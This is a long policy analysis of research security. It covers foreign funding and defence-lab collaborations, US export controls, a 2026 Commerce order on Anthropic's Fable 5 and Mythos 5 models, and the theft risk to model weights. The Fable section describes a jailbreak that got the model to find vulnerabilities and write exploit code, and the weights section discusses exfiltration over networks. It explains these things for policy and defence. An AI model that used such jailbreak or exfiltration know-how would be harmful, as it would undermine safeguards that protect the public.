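If MI5 is right, the sponsor in the CGTRI case concealed the ties and deceived at least some of the researchers. The sponsor gained access through research funding, which lets a funder choose the topic and see the results. The choice of topics is a large part of MI5's argument.

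### Money from listed entities

American universities report foreign gifts and contracts to the Education Department. Schecter, Ingram and colleagues (2026) reviewed those records for CBS News in *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities*. Officials told them that dozens of universities had received a combined $27.6 million in roughly the second half of 2025 from entities on at least one of ten federal watch lists. A company that develops aeronautics for China's armed forces, for example, gave more than $7 million to three universities. The records also cover earlier years. The largest amount, disclosed in 2020, was $22.6 million for a 50-year contract between the Beijing Institute of Technology and Bryant University in Rhode Island, or about $450,000 a year.

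The Education Department also has a longer-running total of $405 million, which Newsweek's *US Universities Got Over $300M From Sanctioned China Entities* (2026) breaks down. Chinese entities made 527 of the 697 donations and gave $309 million. Another $66 million came from Russia, mostly for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which told its Russian partner after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine that it was ending their collaboration. Newsweek describes the donors as currently sanctioned entities, so the total may include gifts that universities accepted before the donors were sanctioned.

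These figures come from the universities' own disclosures, so they are not evidence of concealment. Jeffrey Stoff, who heads the Center for Research Security & Integrity, an American non-profit, told Newsweek that universities don't disclose everything, and any hidden money would be missing from the totals. A dollar figure also doesn't show what the donor received in return, which could be a research report or only a name on a building. The US government is treating the money as a risk anyway. Schecter and colleagues report that in July 2026 the State Department warned university governing boards that federal agencies would check for funding from listed entities and could withdraw federal funding.

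### Papers with Chinese defence laboratories

The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a think tank affiliated with the US Air Force, documented academic exchanges or contacts between foreign universities and Chinese defence institutes from 2015 to 2025, according to Greene in *US Air Force report reveals Australian universities collaborated with Beijing*. These included "long-term" cooperation between the University of Sydney and Chinese defence laboratories. A record of contacts is not enough to establish the collaboration described in the headline, because a contact may be a shared project or a single visit.

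Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, used a narrower and clearer method. They identified laboratories that the Chinese government designates as defence laboratories, then searched the scientific literature from January 2019 to July 2025 for papers that researchers there had written with American institutions. They also looked for papers that credited US federal funding and added up the grants.

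They found 45 such laboratories and nearly 1,800 joint papers. About a third of the papers involved three laboratories that work on materials for military aerospace. The 313 papers that credited federal funds drew on at least $943.5 million in grants to American institutions, nearly 72% of it from the National Science Foundation. That is about $3 million a paper, which suggests that the total includes whole grants, only part of which paid for the joint work.

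According to the paper, basic internet searches would have exposed many of the laboratories. But most of the 45 omit "defence" from their English names, so an American scientist could have worked with one without realising it.

Other organisations have counted different things. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, covers Pentagon-funded papers. *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025), by Strider, a company that sells intelligence on research security risks, counts "instances of collaboration".

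| Source | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strider | Instances of US collaboration with institutes linked to China's armed forces | Since 2017 | More than 100,000 |
| Stoff's earlier count | US papers with institutions that are military or support defence research | January 2019 to January 2025 | About 27,000 |
| Stoff and colleagues | US papers with designated defence laboratories | January 2019 to July 2025 | Nearly 1,800 |
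| House Select Committee on the CCP | Pentagon-funded papers with China's defence research and industrial base | June 2023 to June 2025 | Over 700 |
| Stoff and colleagues | Papers with designated defence laboratories that credit US federal funds | January 2019 to July 2025 | 313 |

### Why counting papers does not count thefts

The largest total is more than 300 times the smallest, mainly because each organisation chose a different definition. None of the totals measures thefts. The number of thefts is *Np* + *q*, where *N* is the number of joint projects, *p* is the average number of thefts per project and *q* is the number of thefts elsewhere. A bibliographic study gives a rough estimate of *N* but not of *p* or *q*. If 1,800 papers came from 1,800 separate projects, those projects would account for about two thefts if *p* were 0.1% and 90 if it were 5%.

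Thefts such as Xu's fall under *q*, since a spy has no reason to publish with the victim. If the United States banned all joint work with these laboratories, the number of joint papers would fall towards zero, but thefts could rise because a state that had lost open access would have more reason to steal.

Stoff and colleagues concede that co-authorship reveals little about the nature of a partnership, and that a paper may reflect work done several years earlier. But their argument doesn't depend on theft, because they regard working with a designated defence laboratory as among the most critical risks to national security, even when the research is fundamental or has a civilian purpose. On that premise, each joint paper is itself a failure, and the count measures the problem fairly well. Readers who think collaboration does harm only when the partner gains something it could not otherwise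 get will also need to know what the laboratory learned. The premise is most convincing for the several laboratories among the 45 that are inside weapons design and production facilities, where staff could use what they learn almost immediately.

### A published paper on target detection

Suppose an American university group and a Chinese defence laboratory jointly publish a method for detecting small moving objects in satellite images. The National Science Foundation funds the American team, its Chinese counterpart funds the other, and the paper names both funders. The collaboration is open and needs no licence, but the method could find a warship as well as a fishing boat in distress. Ashdown told The Record in 2024 that the grey area of projects with unforeseen security effects was growing, and gave AI research as a prime example.

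Parts of this case are easy to classify. The route is a joint project with open funding, which is legal and passes tacit knowledge in both directions. Stoff and colleagues would count the paper in both their 1,800 and their 313, but it adds no evidence of theft. Research security has not failed under the American definition, because nobody misappropriated anything, but a European official could still call the transfer undesirable.

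It is harder to say whether China's armed forces gained from the project. Any military can read the published paper. If the American team would have published the same result alone, the Chinese laboratory gained only access to it perhaps nine months early and know-how, such as which images fool the detector. The know-how could be useful for much longer than nine months. But if the main idea came from the Chinese side, the American team may have gained more, and might have had no result without the project.

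Small changes to the facts would change how this case is judged. If the Chinese team's money had come from CGTRI through a partner who concealed it, this would be a case of undisclosed ties. A British co-author who knew the source and continued after the alert could face prosecution. If a visiting student had copied unreleased satellite images from the American group's server, that would be theft. The published paper could be identical in all these cases, and a bibliographic study would count each as one joint publication.

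## Open publication, export licences and foreign nationals

The joint paper on target detection needed no licence because US export law largely exempts research that scientists intend to publish. The exemption reflects a Cold War policy. In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that the Soviets had acquired a good deal of American technology, but very little of it through open science. In September 1985 President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under this directive, fundamental research stays unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any work that national security requires it to keep secret.

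Louisiana Tech University's guidance for researchers uses the definition of fundamental research in the directive NSDD-189. The definition covers "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, because companies and governments ordinarily restrict those results. Statutes override NSDD-189, so whether researchers need a licence depends on export law.

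### What the exemptions cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. Separate State Department rules cover weapons and some space equipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (section 734.8 of the EAR) exempts such technology and software if the researchers intend to publish it. Its definition of fundamental research resembles the one in NSDD-189 but omits the contrast with industry, so a company laboratory that publishes freely can qualify. A university laboratory that signs away its right to publish cannot, because research is fundamental only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons".

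The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts technology or software as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. It also exempts a manuscript that its author sends to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers with the intention of publishing it. Some encryption software and files for making guns remain controlled even after publication.

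The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also exempts teaching in a university's catalogue courses. All these exemptions cover only information and software, so a laser isn't exempt just because a university owns it. An item that is "subject to the EAR" is within the bureau's jurisdiction, but it needs a licence only if another part of the rules requires one.

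A sponsor's contract terms can end the exemption. According to guidance from the University of California, research no longer counts as fundamental if the sponsor may decide to withhold the results. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns that limits on who may take part can have the same effect. A clause that keeps foreign nationals off a project may therefore bring the whole project under export control. Researchers can also lose the exemption by deciding to withhold a result.

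The exemption still applies if a sponsor briefly delays a paper to protect patent rights or checks that it doesn't give away confidential information the sponsor supplied. If the researchers accept stricter terms, the exemption doesn't apply until those terms expire.

Leading AI companies keep many of their training methods secret, so the exemption for fundamental research does not cover those methods. Even so, a foreign engineer at one of these companies needs a licence only if a BIS control applies to the particular technology.

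### Deemed exports

Under section 734.13, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes object code from this rule. Object code is the version of a program that computers run and people can't easily read.

The rule applies to students and tourists as well as employees, but not to permanent residents (green card holders) or refugees with protected status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a release can occur. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the example of someone in the United States sharing infrared camera technology with a Chinese national, which the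 law may treat as a transfer to China.

### One laboratory, three decisions

Suppose a doctoral student from China, in the United States on a student visa, joins a university group that works on infrared detectors. The group develops and publishes a method for reducing noise. It makes its samples on an etching machine that is on the control list for China. A manufacturer also gives the group a confidential detector design to test the method on. The detector's technology is on the same list.

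The method needs no licence. The group was free to publish from the start, so the student could work on the method before the paper came out, and the group could send the draft to a reviewer in Beijing.

Using the machine needs no licence either, because the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code, and the machine stays in the laboratory. However, the manufacturer's unpublished instructions for building or overhauling the machine may be controlled technology, and giving them to the student could require a licence. Shipping the machine to China would require one.

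Only the confidential design needs a licence before the student may see it. The exemption for fundamental research covers the project's results but not the design, though many researchers would assume it covers both. A note to section 734.8 excludes controlled technology that someone releases to researchers so that they can do the work. The group can apply for a licence, keep the design away from the student, or ask the manufacturer for a version it is willing to publish. If it does none of these, showing the design at a group meeting would be an unlicensed export to China.

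Small changes in the facts would change these answers. If the student had a green card, there would be no deemed export. If the student had since become a Canadian citizen, BIS would treat the release as an export to Canada, which needs a licence far less often. The manufacturer may check the group's draft for its own secrets without affecting the method's exemption. If it can veto the paper for any other reason, the method also loses its exemption, and the student may need a licence to keep working on it.

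The law works fairly well here because each item is distinct and someone clearly receives it. An AI model that a company runs on its own computers is harder to fit into these categories, because users receive its answers but not the model itself.

### The order on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

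On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The quotation is from a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

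Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. But Commerce had not previously used one to cut off every foreign national in the world.

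Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries.

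The stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick's letter included no evidence for this, and the two sides then gave very different accounts of what had led to it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, which came mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. A trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, in *Trump admin says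 Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent statutory process.

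On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

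If those tests are right, Chinese military intelligence did not need Fable for anything in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran the tests and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so its claim is easier to check than the government's. Commerce published neither its order nor its evidence. Officials could reply that the flaws mattered less than the failed safeguard. Fable shares a model with Mythos, and a wider jailbreak might have given anyone with an account the hacking abilities Anthropic was reserving for its partners. No tester had found such a jailbreak, though Anthropic thought someone eventually would.

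### What changed in eighteen days

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable remained, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic reported that Commerce's AI testing centre had examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the order, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

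Anthropic had also promised to give officials earlier access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. DW reports that Lutnick tied the withdrawal to such commitments, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. According to Bove (2026), he wrote on X that he had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

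Neither the underlying model nor the law had changed. Commerce had gained a patch for one technique and a closer relationship with the company. The licence requirement seems to have worked mainly as leverage in a negotiation. Congress did not design export licences for that purpose, though the requirement may have got officials what they wanted.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The strongest objection to the order is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send a prompt and get text back, while the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

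*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on Harvard Law Review's blog, adds an argument from BIS's definitions. In 2016 BIS explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce might reply that users can extract a model's abilities from its answers by distillation. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and BIS still excludes object code from the deemed export rule. That analogy applies only to foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an ordinary export of software.

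The House of Representatives seems to have shared the doubt. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending in June. The vote is not conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument, based on the model's answers instead of the model itself. The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. If Fable writes working attack code for a user in Moscow, Anthropic has arguably sent controlled technology to Russia, wherever the weights are. But Lutnick's order fits this argument poorly, because it named the two models, identified no controlled items that their answers would help to build, and applied regardless of what users asked for.

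Commerce could also have relied on a power that doesn't require an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) explains that in 2018 Congress told the president to control certain activities of Americans in connection with foreign military intelligence services. Running a model for such a service might qualify. But an order on that basis would have covered help to those services, not to a nurse in Toronto.

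The order was probably easiest to defend in court as it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, because some of them work directly with the weights, and giving someone the weights probably is a release of technology. This part of the order also made the least practical sense, because it kept the company's engineers away from the model they had to fix.

### Military intelligence and the rest of the world

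Section 744.22 of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, names six countries (Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela) and extends to a few others, such as Iran and North Korea. It defines the forbidden use narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing listed military items in support of a military intelligence organisation. On its face, this has nothing to do with most of Fable's users. BIS may require licences only for "specific exports", and a requirement covering every transaction with every foreigner does not easily fit that description.

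The government's case is stronger because the rule covers diversion as well as direct sales. A Russian officer can open an account from Portugal under a false name, and Anthropic had admitted that it could not verify nationality. A list of countries offers little protection if any account might be a front. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk, but considers a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The diversion argument is also broad, since it would apply to nearly any online service with a military use.

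The government would do better to base the worldwide scope on section 4817, which covers emerging technologies and has no such list of countries. Commerce had never used that power, according to an export control expert cited in Dawn. But four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the section requires, and whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A private letter that took effect the same evening does not appear to meet the public notice requirement, though Commerce might argue that interim controls exist for emergencies.

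### Was Fable already published?

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have argued that Fable was published software under section 734.7, which would put it outside BIS's jurisdiction. The section covers subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the information, and hundreds of millions of people could use Fable.

This seems the weakest of the three objections. Anthropic offered the public a service and never distributed the weights, so subscribers could copy and pass on only the model's answers. Mythos was not public at all, since only selected partners could use it. An open-weight model is the clear example of a published model, because anyone may download and share it.

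The objection is also hard to reconcile with the argument about hosted models. If "the model" means the weights, Anthropic did not publish them, but its customers did not receive them either. If it means the service, the public had access, but the government can then more easily argue that foreigners received something. Anthropic or a customer could plead both arguments in the alternative, but would probably win on only one.

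No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded Commerce's powers under the 2018 Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban*, 2026). It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Commerce could therefore issue a similar order, and the next company would know no more about its legality than Anthropic did. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that allied governments and businesses, which lost access without warning, now have to treat American models as something Washington can switch off.

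### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips but also put some model weights on the control list for the first time. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations but did not cover open-weight models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement.

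| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled item | Weights of the largest closed models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access to them |
| Developers covered | Any above the threshold | Anthropic |
| Ordinary users abroad | Unaffected | Licence required |
| Form | Published regulation | Private letter |
| Outcome | Commerce announced its rescission after four months | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |

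The 2025 rule had a much stronger legal basis. Rozenshtein considers model weights best suited to export control because they are the technology itself. The rule also applied the same threshold to every developer, which counters the suspicion that officials had singled out Anthropic. That suspicion was plausible because the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company after it refused to allow some military uses of its models.

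However, a control on weights would not have dealt with the danger that Lutnick described, because a foreign officer can use Fable through a false account without obtaining the weights. Such a control mainly deters companies from sending weights abroad, which closed developers have little wish to do anyway, and a licence requirement would not stop a thief. To control access, Commerce will probably need the Remote Access Security Act or something like it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could meanwhile define the worrying capabilities in a temporary entry on its control list, so that developers know in advance what would trigger a licence.

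### Classifying AI research

Some proposals would restrict the ideas behind the models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether the government could classify AI research as the Atomic Energy Act classifies some information about nuclear weapons. Under that law, the information is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government, a rule lawyers call "born secret". A similar rule for AI would let an agency classify a training method that a company or university had discovered, and publishing it would then carry penalties.

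This partly agrees with NSDD-189, which makes classification the proper way to keep research secret. But it would reverse the directive's default by making whole areas of private research secret unless an official released them.

Mark and Scher's best historical evidence is from 1940, when physicists led by Leo Szilard held back several papers, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Withholding the correct result may have delayed Germany by years. But the physicists withheld it voluntarily, and the basic science of fission was already in print, as much of the basic science of today's AI models is now.

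The main legal obstacle in the United States is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Banning a paper before it appears is a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government would have to show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect academic AI research to have full protection and commercial research perhaps somewhat less. Model weights probably have none, so it would be easier to restrict the release of a model than a paper about how to train it. Mark and Scher also think Congress would have to pass a new law.

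Export licensing has faced free-speech challenges before. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement to get a licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed that his source code was speech. An appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which instructs a machine and expresses nothing to a reader, but its decision never became binding precedent. The born-secret rule has been seriously tested only once, in 1979, when a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the design of hydrogen bombs. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

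A new way of training AI models would be harder to suppress than a bomb design. The government would have to persuade a judge that publishing a paper on, say, cheaper training threatens immediate and irreparable harm, even though the harm would depend on what others later built with the method. It would also have to act before somebody else found the same method, which might take only months. Classification would help most with a discovery that is far ahead of the field and dangerous in itself, and such discoveries may be rare.

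A classification law would also harm some groups more than others. Universities would lose the right to publish, and foreign researchers, many of whom could not get a clearance, would have to leave the work. The leading AI companies already keep their best methods secret, so for them the law would add criminal penalties and shrink the pool of people they could hire, but it would not keep hackers out of their computers.

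## Protecting frontier AI models from theft

Export licences and classification restrain only people who obey the law, so an AI company has to rely mostly on its own security to stop thieves. Three of its assets are worth stealing: the model weights, the training methods (often called algorithmic secrets) and the data. Each needs different protection because different people could use it and it leaks in different ways.

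### Weights, methods and data

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at once, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and can train it further for other purposes. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so even a state or criminal group that could not have built the model might be able to run it with a few good engineers. But the weights lose much of their value within months, as better models appear.

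Training methods are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, calls a stolen method a "generative advantage" because a developer can apply it to one model after another. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training. Someone who stole this idea before it was published would not have obtained a model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

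A thief can't apply a stolen method without the necessary chips, data and engineers, but could sell it to someone who has them. The advantage a method gives can last from a few weeks to years before others discover it.

Stolen methods would ease a rival's shortage of chips but probably not remove it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. At the estimated rate of improvement, making up a sevenfold shortage would take almost two years of progress in methods. American companies are probably less than two years ahead in methods, since Chinese models follow theirs by months.

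Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with perhaps a tenth of the computing power. The saving is smaller than it sounds, because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of one model, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek's engineers also developed some of their methods themselves, which weakens the case for secrecy, since the rivals best able to use a stolen method are also the most likely to find it on their own.

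Data is the least discussed of the three. Any developer can collect public web pages, so the valuable data is what a company has paid people to produce, such as worked problems, graded answers and conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* indicates that these collections can be enormous. To use the data, a thief needs chips and staff who can train models. The data probably keeps its value longer than weights do, since a correct solution to a chemistry problem stays correct, but a problem is of little use for training once a model can solve it easily.

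| Target | Who could use it | What else they need | How fast its value fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone able to run a large model | Chips to run it, a few engineers | Mostly within months |
| Methods | Developers that train large models | Many chips, data, research staff | Weeks to years |
| Data | Developers that train models | Chips, training staff | Probably slowly in settled subjects |

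The targets overlap, since weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

### How long a copy takes

Size is the one natural defence that model weights have, because larger files take longer to copy. Copying a model with *N* parameters of *b* bytes each over a connection of *r* bits per second takes 8*Nb*/*r* seconds. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits, compared with about 3,000 bytes for a page of text.

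| Connection speed | 2.8 terabytes of weights | One page describing a method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | About 6 hours | Instant |
| 100 megabits per second | About 2.6 days | Instant |
| 1 megabit per second | About 260 days | A fortieth of a second |

At the slowest of these speeds, copying the weights would take longer than the lead a thief hopes to close. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier in early December 2026. A company could make a full copy take longer than that by keeping all outgoing traffic from the machines that store its weights below about 2.8 megabits per second. It would also have months to notice the theft.

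Such a limit is hard to keep, because a company that sells access to its model has to send answers out. Sending a million 4,000-byte answers an hour takes about 9 megabits per second, and a popular service sends far more. The company therefore has to separate the answers from everything else and check that the traffic leaving its machines matches what customers asked for. A network limit also does not stop someone from walking out with a storage device, so the data centre needs physical security too.

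None of this protects a training method that is short enough to write on a page or memorize. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to defend. Experts who took part in their study said the attention mechanism, which nearly all of today's language models use, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

### The Linwei Ding case

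The best documented theft from a leading AI developer involved designs and know-how rather than a finished model. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took information about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, including chip blueprints meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

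Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, then founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and served as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government and wrote that he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power.

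The original indictment describes how Google discovered the theft. In early December 2023, the company noticed that Ding had uploaded files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which were about 19 months old. By then, Ding had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

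The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. He upheld the theft counts. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

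The court had scheduled sentencing for 1 September, with a maximum of ten years for each theft count. By October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (an investor in Chinese start-ups) and three entities connected to MiraclePlus.

Google is one of the world's richest technology companies, yet it took more than a year to notice even a clumsy thief. A more careful one might have lasted longer, though Google may well have tightened its controls since 2023. The thief's acquittal on espionage makes little difference to the loss, because a man who steals to make himself rich can still bring a foreign state the technology it wants, without the involvement of an intelligence officer.

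### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating an AI company's defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are each defined by the kind of attacker that a company could probably stop from stealing its weights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five matching levels for training methods.

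| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures for protecting methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Established industry practice |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Formal classification of secrets, insider-threat programme, divided networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | Isolated facilities, intensive vetting, limits on travel and communication |
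| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | Stricter versions of the same, probably with government help |

The top level is extremely demanding. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn this level into requirements for data centres, the attackers it is meant to stop may have expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art".

The 2024 report identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The 2026 study counts 44 ways to attack methods. The 20 specialists in AI and security it relied on rated threats from people, such as an employee who talks too freely, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. These ratings are expert judgement, not a record of actual thefts, but the Ding case is consistent with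 them.

A company can choose different security levels for different assets. It might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thinks foreign states are more likely to target the weights. Protecting methods is also more disruptive than protecting weights at the same level, because methods are in documents, chats and people's heads, so protecting them restricts how everyone works.

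### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (also covered in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, 2026). If the rating is right, the companies can probably keep out criminal gangs but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

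The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). This is a fair objection to the exact number, because an outsider can easily miss a defence that the company doesn't advertise or a weakness that it hides.

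It does little to rebut the main finding, because Anthropic had already conceded it. According to Faisal, the company's August risk report treated two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together software flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the standard needed to stop them and that it was investing heavily to meet it. A company preparing to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate its weakness, so this admission is better evidence than the leaked rating.

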